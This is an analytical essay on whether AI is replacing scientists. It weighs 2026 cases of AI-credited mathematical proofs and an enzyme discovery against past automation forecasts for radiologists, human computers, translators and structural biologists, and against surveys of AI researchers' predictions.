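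Buckmaster attributes the basic idea behind the pair's work to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years constructing blowups with rougher forces. Scientific American noted that many experts had always imagined the prize problem without any outside force, so some might see OpenAI's proof as using a loophole. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup without a force, with heavy AI assistance, as Tao reported that month. The stronger proof therefore came from two mathematicians working closely with AI rather than from OpenAI, which mainly managed agents.

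### The paper signed by Claude

On 2 December, Anthropic released a paper that names its model Claude as the author. It settles the invariant subspace problem, which concerns operators, or rules that transform the points of a space. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a separable infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles; "separable" rules out those that are too large) must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

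*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how Anthropic divided the credit. An internal Claude model produced the paper and the Lean proof, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the work and improved its presentation. From this we know who had the idea, but not how many other problems the model had tried or what its prompts contained.

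The audit shows what checking involves when a computer can verify the logic. Three separate proof checkers accepted the argument, but the statement they verified could still have been the wrong one. Mathematicians had found similar operators in the 1980s on Banach spaces, a more general kind of space, so a proof about those would not have been new. The auditors expanded every definition and found that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. They also removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, and confirmed that the proof then failed.

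Journal review was still pending on 6 December, but referees have little left to decide about whether the theorem is true. The theorem is the opposite of what two preprints from 2023 claimed.

People's main contribution after the proof was to explain it. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step account of the construction within days. This is useful to other mathematicians, but the result didn't depend on it. Of the three cases, this one looks most like replacement, although the evidence is incomplete unless Anthropic publishes the prompts and failed attempts.

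The name on a paper is a poor measure of AI's contribution. Twelve days earlier, another result from Anthropic was credited to a human, the mathematician Alpöge. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the work of a mathematician helped by Claude. The two results may have been credited differently because the work was divided differently, or because people chose to describe it differently. A forecaster who counted papers signed by AI would be measuring both the division of work and the choice of description.

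### Anthropic's enzyme system

In biology, even deciding what counts as a discovery is harder. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found a group of enzymes resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic said that its scientists had given "only high-level direction". Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) reported that researchers had prompted about 950 agents to search a huge DNA database, and that nobody yet knew what the enzyme system does.

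The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, questioned how independent the discovery was. He said the Copenhagen team had shared unpublished work with Claude that matched Anthropic's finding. CNN (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, adds that the agents searched for 21 hours. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

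The match alone is weak evidence of a leak, because two groups that look for unusual patterns in the same public DNA data will sometimes find the same one. Anthropic could settle the matter by letting an outside expert read the agents' prompts and logs. If the instructions described a CRISPR-like repeat next to an unknown enzyme, people supplied much of the idea, but if the instructions only asked for anything unusual, the agents found it themselves.

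If they did, Anthropic would deserve less credit because the Copenhagen team was first, but the result would matter just as much to the question of whether AI is replacing scientists. Agents would have needed less than a day for a search that expert biologists considered worth doing. Even so, they would have replaced scientists only in the search. Somebody still has to find out what the enzymes do. Anthropic has built a laboratory for such work, and it expects agents there to assist scientists, since it says they will "collaborate with humans in every step of the process".

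### Counting solved problems

Single cases can be unrepresentative, so another approach is to count solved problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 were solved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four, so the annual rate was 16 times the old record.

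The count is good evidence that AI does more than find counterexamples, which a computer might do by trying one candidate after another. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release.

Any such total depends on the list and on what counts as solved. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance using language models' judgments, and says the ranking isn't an expert consensus. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release covered 90 of those 500. But about 27% of the release's results solved only special cases, and ProofAtlas still lists 243 of its 500 problems as open with some cases solved. The recorded date of a solution can also be wrong. Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that 111 problems on a well-known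 list of Paul Erdős's questions changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

djbinder's count measures how fast problems are falling, not whether AI needs mathematicians to solve them. It includes results from people with heavy AI assistance as well as results from AI alone, so the total would be 32 whether mathematicians had been essential to all of them or to none. To learn about replacement, one would have to answer the six questions for each result and count the autonomous ones separately.

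The list also contains only problems that people posed and considered important. Mathematicians had already solved some of the other 68 before 2026, and at the recent pace the rest would run out in less than 13 months. After that, progress would depend on finding new questions worth asking. People who can do this well will become more valuable as the old problems run out, but only if AI can't. The count would be the same either way until the list was nearly empty.

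### Choosing, checking and understanding

So far, people have mostly chosen the problems, though AI doesn't always solve the one it was given. Anthropic once asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. The model failed, but it raised the proven share of zeros on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. This result was worthwhile, though nobody had asked for it. More results like this would suggest that AI can also choose problems.

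Computers are quickly taking over the checking, but not completely. In May 2026, nine outside mathematicians verified OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points, according to The Decoder. By October, 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, which left about 216 for people to check. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such withdrawals and repairs normal for advanced mathematics. Nobody had yet confirmed that all the formal statements matched the original problems.

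This changes the role of outside experts, who once decided whether a proof was right and now spend more of their time on what it means. The formal statement of OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is only nine lines long and uses standard definitions, so specialists had little to do to confirm it. The number theorist Frank Calegari instead explained that the result was surprising because mathematicians had expected any result that strong to come with a proof of the full hypothesis.

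The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference therefore now requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. It also limits each author to five submissions and makes submissions public under their authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. Even with these rules, the conference received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

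The rise in submissions suggests that reviewers' attention is a bottleneck, which is a sign of assistance as long as the results need human review. The videos are weaker evidence because they show only that computer scientists want authors to understand their papers. The theorems could still be true and useful if the authors didn't understand them. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a similar proposal for hiring. A group of theory faculty want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test how well the candidate understands them. If employers adopt the proposal, a long list of publications will no longer be enough to get a job.

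Whether research needs human understanding depends on what happens after a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them in many new ways, some of them practical. Aaronson sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but adds that one could also leave the understanding and applying to AI. Following the citations would be one way to find out whether human understanding is needed. If AI systems that had read only the raw proofs produced the next advances as quickly as people who had studied the explanations, human understanding would be valuable to people but no longer necessary for progress.

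### When the test is an experiment

Most of the evidence for replacement comes from mathematics, where a computer can reject a wrong answer with almost no effort. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have been in areas where checking is relatively fast. In the formula for expert time, Lean brings *c* close to zero, so even a 95% failure rate adds little expert time. If each test takes a technician three weeks, the same failure rate means 60 weeks of work for every success.

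AI can get around this by making better guesses. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Anthropic published the results itself, but two outside laboratories tested the designs, which makes them more convincing than a company's opinion of its own model. The results show AI doing well at design, while people did the laboratory work.

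AI can also speed up the analysis. Claude Opus 5 took about 20 minutes to report a compound's purity from a laboratory's raw test files and a two-sentence prompt. Its figure was 96.4%, and the laboratory's own was 96.33%. The model replaced a chemist's work on that step, but somebody had already made the compound and run the chemical test.

Autonomous laboratories, in which AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, could automate the rest. The best-known warning comes from A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that its robots had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The robots had produced powders as intended, but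 the automated analysis had misidentified their contents. Human specialists had to find the mistake, and no equivalent of Lean could have caught it.

A more recent trial avoided this problem because its goal was easy to measure. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, aiming to find a cheaper way to make protein outside living cells. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost fell by 40% compared with the previous best method. People chose the goal and still prepared and loaded the materials.

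That is good evidence that AI can run a long series of experiments when a machine can score each one, but weaker evidence about research where nobody knows in advance what to measure. Anthropic's enzyme system would be a harder test, because its function is unknown and no single number would reveal it. If agents worked out which experiments to run, technicians only followed the agents' instructions, and an independent laboratory confirmed the function, AI would have done much more of a biologist's job than searching a database.

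## How predictions of replacing expert occupations turned out

Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted when machines would replace experts, and many of their deadlines have passed. The most famous predictions failed. But machines did eliminate one occupation that science used to depend on, and they are now shrinking another skilled profession, translation.

### Herbert Simon's forecasts

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version of a talk Herbert Simon gave to a meeting of operations researchers in November 1957. The talk contained four predictions for the next ten years. The best-known, quoted by Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed AI predictions, was that a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion", "unless the rules bar it from competition". Another was that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical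 theorem.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion by 1968, but that year the strongest programs still played well below master level. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 29 years late. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who read about the chess program behind the forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". Simon and Newell knew more about computers than this reader did, but they underestimated how far their methods were from top-level play.

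Computers came to beat the best chess players, as forecast, but professional players kept their jobs because audiences pay to watch people play. For years afterwards, teams of people and computers could still beat computers alone.

When the theorem forecast came true depends on what counts as "important". In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The forecast was almost 30 years late if that proof counts, or almost 60 years late if nothing before the results of 2026 does.

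In 1965, in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". By 1985, companies were using expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to narrow problems such as choosing the parts for a computer order, but these programs could do nothing outside their rules. The forecast failed because machines still couldn't do most of the work people did. Employment in the United States had grown by about half since 1965, but that growth doesn't refute the forecast, because Simon had expected people to keep working in the jobs where they had the greatest advantage over machines.

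### Radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, by 2021. The New Republic quotes him as adding that it might take ten years, until 2026.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was present for Hinton's remark, separates its prediction from its advice. The prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images was within Hinton's expertise, but whether to stop training radiologists also depended on many things outside it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Hinton later said the remark had been only about image analysis.

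Even for image analysis, the prediction was only partly right. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025, American regulators had cleared over 700 radiology models. But most looked for a single finding in a single type of image, and together the models covered only a small fraction of the scans radiologists read. Their accuracy could fall by up to 20 percentage points at hospitals that hadn't supplied the test data, and one model mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

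Earlier software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms did well in trials in the 1990s but much less well in practice. From 2001 Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, paid radiologists extra to use it, and by 2010 they used it for about 74% of mammograms. A study found that clinics that adopted such software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who used the software found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without it found 68%. Many of those who used it seemed to treat a lack of warnings as a sign that the film was clear. Medicare stopped the extra payments in 2018.

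According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, the number of American radiologists rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, and the number of training positions rose by a third between 2010 and 2025. Relative to the population, the number of radiologists hardly changed. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. In May 2026, 7,469 radiology jobs were advertised, and about a fifth of them had been open for more than 60 days.

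Britain is short of radiologists too. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortfall of consultants at 32%, or about 2,300 full-time doctors. Even so, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze during 2025, twice the share of the year before, because hospitals were short of money. Since 75% of departments were using AI, anyone who knew about the freezes but not the shortfall might have blamed AI for them.

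### Why radiologists kept their jobs

One explanation is that radiologists do much more than read images. A 2012 study of three hospitals, cited by Mousa, found that radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, teaching, and discussing results with other doctors. By the bottleneck formula, AI that read every image instantly would make these radiologists at most 1/0.64 ≈ 1.6 times as productive.

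However, this can't explain why the number of radiologists grew. If AI had taken over all the reading, hospitals could have handled the same caseload with 64% of their radiologists, and a 25% larger caseload with 80% of them. A reader of Mousa's article also objected that many radiologists now work remotely, reading images all day with almost no patient contact. AI could take over nearly all of that job.

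Law and liability have kept AI from reading scans by itself. American regulators demand much stronger evidence for a tool that works without a doctor than for one that assists a doctor. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes by itself, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. The maker of an autonomous tool that checks eyes for diabetic damage solved this problem by accepting liability for wrong results, as long as the clinic follows strict rules about patients and image quality.

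The British census suggests that law isn't the whole explanation either. Medicare's rules don't apply in Britain, and good enough AI could save doctors a lot of time even if they still had to sign each report. But nearly three quarters of the departments that used AI to help interpret images said it had no effect on their workload, so the tools of 2025 evidently left most of the work to staff.

Finally, demand for scans has grown. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive at plain X-rays and 98% more productive at CT scans. Over the same period, imaging per insured patient in the United States rose by 60%. That growth would have required 26% more of radiologists' time if productivity for all imaging had risen as much as it did for Vancouver's X-rays, but 19% less if it had risen as much as it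 did for the CT scans. Rising demand can therefore save jobs only if it grows faster than productivity. In Britain, complex imaging grew by 5.9% a year over five years, while the number of people who interpret it grew by 3.9%. AI would have needed to make up the difference of about 2% a year to stop the shortage from growing.

Radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so the effects of following Hinton's advice would have lasted for many years. If American hospitals had stopped admitting trainees in 2017, they would now be missing about five classes of roughly 1,200 each, or 6,000 radiologists, which is 16% of the 2022 workforce. Resuming training today wouldn't produce a new radiologist until the early 2030s. The physician writing in the New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

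### Frey and Osborne's 47%

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, and concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk. Frey and Osborne first judged whether a computer could do the whole job in a small number of occupations. They then trained a statistical model on these judgements to estimate the probability for all the others from the skills each required. They gave a vague deadline of "perhaps a decade or two", which means somewhere between 2023 and 2033.

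The 47% is the share of jobs that computers might become able to do. Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs would disappear, but the two are often confused. For example, American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* describes this and similar studies as suggesting that the number of jobs will fall by 9% to 47%. The New Statesman reports that Barack Obama's economic advisers and the Bank of England adopted the method. In 2018 Frey and Osborne published *Automation and the future of work*, a note on how to read the number.

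Total employment is a poor check of such an estimate, since people who lose one job can find another. A better check is whether employment grew more slowly in occupations with high scores. ITIF, a think tank that promotes innovation, found in *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) that occupations with higher scores were only slightly more likely to have lost jobs. ITIF blames the method, which gave high scores to fashion models, school bus drivers and barbers.

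This is good evidence that the scores were of little use for the first nine years. It is weaker evidence about later years, because ITIF published its check two months before the release of ChatGPT. The scores also came from judgements made in 2013 about what would be hard for computers to do, and AI that can write and program has changed which occupations are hard to automate.

### Human computers

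Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was a person who did calculations for a living. Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) describes computers working for banks, governments, navigators and scientists. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) describes how the Langley aeronautical laboratory in Virginia, later part of NASA, set up its first pool of computers, made up of five women, in 1935. Over the next 30 years the laboratory employed hundreds, most of whom had degrees. They took over calculations from engineers, who could then spend their time on other work.

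No famous forecast set a deadline for the end of human computers, the people employed to do calculations. Smithsonian magazine's *Hidden Figures and Human Computers* (2018) says that electronic computers made the occupation obsolete. The change took decades. The first general-purpose electronic computer began work in 1945, and in 1962 the astronaut John Glenn still wanted the mathematician Katherine Johnson to check a machine's results before he went into orbit. According to Dudley Observatory's *What Happened to the Women Computers?*, some institutions had departments of women doing calculations until the 1970s.

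Demand for calculations grew enormously as they got cheaper, but this didn't save human computers' jobs, because machines could do whole calculations without them. By contrast, cheaper scans meant more work for radiologists because each scan still needed a radiologist. The employment formula in the section on headcount, in which elastic demand creates jobs, applies only while each unit of output still requires human work.

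Some human computers found new work with the machines. The Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer* describes how Dorothy Vaughan, who managed a department of human computers at Langley, moved to the electronic computing division and became an expert in FORTRAN, an early programming language. Her occupation disappeared, but her knowledge of mathematics was still useful. Science also lost a route into research. Early in the twentieth century, a job as a computer had let women such as Sallie Pero, who appears in New York's 1915 census, start a research career. A laboratory that replaces its research assistants with AI agents may close off a similar route.

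### Translators

People have predicted that machines would replace translators since at least 2006, when Google Translate appeared, but usually without giving a date. Michigan Public (June 2024) reported that the "great AI massacre of translator jobs" had not arrived, and discussed why translation was hard to automate fully.

Two years later, the Financial Times article *How AI has de-skilled translation* reported that translators' share of American jobs had fallen by almost 20% from its peak, and that their typical pay was now below that of the whole economy. The number of translators had been falling for about five years by then, so the decline had probably already begun when reporters were explaining why it hadn't happened. Reporters were relying on headcount, which is a lagging indicator, and their reports came out later still.

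Llanos-Paredes and Frey (an economist who also co-wrote the 47% estimate) give better evidence that machine translation was responsible. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010 and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. They also report in VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) that machine translation reduced demand for foreign-language skills in other jobs.

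Save the Creators' *Translation Localization*, a campaign page that relays news reports and surveys, gives more dramatic examples. The International Monetary Fund cut its translators and interpreters from 200 to 50. On one online platform, freelance translators' earnings fell by 29.7% after ChatGPT's release. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, more than a third of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI. The campaign chose examples that support its case, and people who have lost work may be more likely to answer the survey, but the national figures point the same way.

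Machine translation didn't have to be as good as a professional to have this effect. Someone who wants to understand a hotel's website will accept a clumsy free translation. The Financial Times argues that imperfect tools often reduce demand for new work, and the value people place on it, before they replace specialists outright. Many translators freelance, so a customer can stop sending them work without dismissing anyone.

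Translation is still partly a case of assistance, because many of the remaining translators correct a machine's draft. If machines have doubled what each translator can do, a 20% fall in employment implies an elasticity of demand of about 0.7, since 2^(0.7 − 1) ≈ 0.8. The same fall could also have happened because machines replaced translators entirely for simple texts and barely changed the work on difficult ones. Data on pay for each kind of text would help distinguish these explanations.

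### Structural biologists

The closest precedent within science is AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Structural biologists usually determine these shapes by experiment, which can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold2's average score was close to what the judges considered equal to experimental accuracy. John Moult, who founded the contest, said the problem was "in some sense" solved. By July 2022, anyone could download predictions for over 200 million proteins.

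*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found no decline in structural biology experiments after AlphaFold2's release. Nobody well known seems to have predicted when the field would end, but an observer in 2021 might reasonably have expected fewer experiments. Up to early 2024, scientists added new experimental structures to the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive, at least as fast as before. More than 60% of the structures near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so scientists weren't just finishing old projects. Leading journals kept publishing experimental structures at a similar rate.

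This is partly because AlphaFold2 made experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, scientists can interpret their measurements much faster if they start from the known structure of a similar protein. For proteins without such a close relative, they can now start from AlphaFold2's prediction. Among crystallography structures with a reported starting point but no close relative, more than half used an AlphaFold2 prediction by the end of the study.

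AlphaFold2's predictions also leave some questions about a protein's structure unanswered. About 10% of the amino acids it positions with very high confidence are meaningfully out of place. It usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a drug developer may need the shape the protein takes when a particular molecule is attached.

Hill and Stein caution that established scientists may keep doing experiments because they are trained to, even if the results add little. Top journals are still interested in the experiments, which is some evidence against this. Better models might also replace the experiments later.

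Studies of which proteins scientists choose are harder to reconcile. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) estimates that AlphaFold2 increased new structures by 41% for proteins whose entire structure it predicts well. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hill and Stein, because the estimate compares proteins with good predictions to others. If scientists used to solve 50 structures of each kind and now solve 58.5 with good predictions and 41.5 others, the ratio has risen by 41% but the total is still 100.

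Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures for unsolved proteins, and fewer structures with entirely new shapes. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found instead that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after the release. In all three studies, however, scientists are still doing experiments.

The most favorable figure comes from a study by the Innovation Growth Lab. According to Ryu's *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, the study found that AlphaFold2 users added 45% to 49% more structures than similar scientists who didn't use it. Google DeepMind supported the study, although the lab says in *Impacts of AI in Science* that it kept full control. Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold2, so some of the difference may have existed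 before they adopted it.

These studies count structures and papers, not people, so they would not show whether a laboratory had solved as many structures as before with half the staff. The specialists most exposed to AlphaFold2 were also the computational biologists who had spent decades trying to predict structures, not the experimenters. Hill and Stein mention a study of academic laboratories in that area, in which those run by life scientists responded to the release of the first AlphaFold in 2018 by hiring more computer scientists. This is at least a sign that AI changed whom they needed.

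### Comparing the cases

Frey and Osborne's estimate covers hundreds of occupations, so it isn't in the table. Four features might explain why the occupations in the table fared so differently.

| | Radiologists | Human computers | Translators | Structural biologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the job that machines could do | Small so far | Nearly all | Large for routine texts | One step, predicting the usual shape |
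| Who bears the cost of an error | Patients, doctors and insurers | The engineers who use the result | The customer, often at little cost | Scientists who build on the structure |
| Does demand grow as prices fall? | Yes | Yes, enormously | Not enough to keep all the jobs | Probably, since many proteins were unsolved |
| Does the law require a person? | In practice, for most scans | No | Only for some documents | No |
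| Result | More jobs, higher pay | Occupation disappeared | Fewer jobs, lower pay | Experiments continued, jobs not counted |

Of the possible explanations, the share of the job that machines could do fits the outcomes best. Growing demand didn't save the jobs of human computers, and structural biologists did well without legal protection. Law and liability seem to matter most when a machine is already good enough to work alone, as with the tool for detecting diabetic eye damage. Most radiology software hadn't reached that point by 2025.

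Four cases are too few to establish a rule, though. With four features and four occupations, it is easy to find an explanation that fits, especially after seeing the results. The features also influence each other, since errors with serious consequences lead to strict laws, which slow the development of tools that could do more of the job.

Many scientists seem less protected by these features than radiologists are. No law requires a person to prove a theorem or design a machine-learning experiment, and a company that relies on an AI system's research often bears the consequences of any errors itself. The company can therefore hand the work over to AI as soon as it trusts the results. Research that involves patients is closer to radiology, because doctors remain legally responsible for the patients.

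### Famous failures

Hinton's remark is famous largely because it was wrong. It has an entry in Boys Who Cried AI, which deliberately lists only failed predictions. A correct prediction that typists or telephone operators would lose their jobs makes a duller story, so fewer people repeat it. Suppose half of 100 predictions come true, and journalists retell 40 of the failures and 10 of the successes. Their readers will then think 80% of such predictions fail.

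People also forget the occupations that disappeared. Few would list "computer" as an expert profession today, although the job often required a degree in mathematics. A current list of expert occupations contains only those that machines haven't replaced.

The cases in this section can't correct for that. Human computers and translators are included because machines replaced them or reduced their numbers. To estimate how often such predictions fail, somebody would have to collect all the predictions made in a given year before looking at the results. Of the predictions described here, only Frey and Osborne's comes close, since they scored hundreds of occupations in advance. Their scores turned out to be nearly uninformative, which suggests that experts are bad at telling which occupations machines will replace next, but not that machines will replace none.

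Whether a prediction counts as wrong also depends on when you check it. Simon's chess forecast looked like a failure in 1990, but by 1998 it had come true, though late. Anyone who had concluded when the first deadline passed that computers would never beat the champion would have made a worse mistake than Simon's.

### AI that can learn the remaining tasks

Radiologists could move to other work because their AI tools couldn't learn it. A model that found lung nodules on CT scans couldn't learn to find fractures, let alone discuss a treatment with a surgeon. A hospital needed another model for each new question. If an AI system could also learn a radiologist's other tasks, only the law, liability and patients' preferences would still protect radiologists from replacement.

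Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies doctors' labour markets, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the lesson from radiology is that most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run, as long as AI doesn't reach general intelligence. But people who expect AI to replace scientists usually expect it to reach roughly that level. Radiologists would have kept their jobs despite the narrow tools of the past decade whether or not more general AI will replace them later, so the fact that they kept them hardly changes the odds that it will.

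The electronic computer is a closer match in this respect. It was general within its field, because the same machine could do any calculation someone could program. Human computers therefore couldn't stay ahead of it for long by moving to harder calculations. Vaughan moved to programming instead, and had years to learn it because the machines couldn't program themselves. A scientist who now moves from writing code to directing agents is making a similar change, but agents may learn to direct each other before the scientist gets good at directing them.

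Adoption may also be faster than in past cases. Machines took decades to replace human computers, partly because early machines were rare and expensive. Hospitals must buy, test and insure each new radiology tool. But an AI company can give its researchers a better model on the day training ends. If that model can do the rest of their work, past cases give little reason to expect a delay of decades. They do give a reason to check that the model works as well in the laboratory as it did in the test.

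## How forecasts of AI's research ability turned out

Predictions about what AI will be able to do can often be checked within a year or two, while predictions that machines will replace an occupation can take decades. Since 2022, AI's measured abilities have improved faster than most forecasters expected. Some forecasts of how AI would change work and research overestimated the effect, and others underestimated it.

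### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, led large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. The survey covered 39 tasks, including four kinds of research. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if the laboratory chose to.

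| Task for AI, without further human input | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | 2035 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for such a conference | 2042 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, including choosing what to prove | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 |

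OpenAI's agents proved their Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, about 24 years before the last of these dates. A strict judge might not count it, because OpenAI's staff moved agents between problems. Claude's solution of the invariant subspace problem may fit the question better, since the question allowed other long-standing problems, but Claude's prompts aren't public.

One event happening early doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, because a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 includes some chance that it happens in 2026. If the chance had been the same every year, the total over the first three years would have been about 7%. The theorem question is only partly settled. OpenAI's October release solved more than 200 open problems, but people had posed them, and the question required AI to choose its own.

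The surveys also asked when AI would be able to do everything.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that AI can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which forecasters gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Dates for specific tasks moved much less, by an average of one year, and not always earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later.

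Some early forecasts did well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports the results of a 2016 survey, gives 2024 as the expected date for AI to translate languages and 2026 for it to write high-school essays. The first date was about right, and the second was a few years too late.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one in early 2026. People who cite 2047 as AI researchers' current forecast are therefore citing opinions from before AI agents could do much research.

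### Tasks, occupations and the wording of questions

The gap of about 70 years between "every task" and "every occupation" is hard to justify, because if an AI system can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it can presumably do every job made up of those tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ. Respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or they may have estimated when employers would adopt AI, although they were told to consider only whether it was feasible. Those who got the occupation question had also just been thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

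One of those jobs was AI researcher, which respondents expected to become fully automatable later than any of the 39 tasks, later than surgery, and later than when AI could do every task. Asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics, followed by one in the sciences. They may know about difficulties in their own work that outsiders miss, but people in other professions probably believe the same about theirs.

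Their date for AI researchers was also unstable. Between 2022 and 2023 it moved about 22 years earlier, with a confidence interval of 9 to 35 years, while the date for surgeons moved by six years and the date for truck drivers hardly moved. This comparison covers only respondents who named the year in which the probability would reach 50%. Others estimated the probability for each of several fixed years, which tends to produce later dates. For AI that can do every task, the first method gave 17 years and the second gave 34. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so anyone comparing two surveys should first check that they asked the question in the same way.

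### What tournaments and expert panels got wrong

Questions in forecasting tournaments are narrower and have fixed deadlines, which makes them easier to score. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including experts in fields such as AI and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what later happened.

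| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

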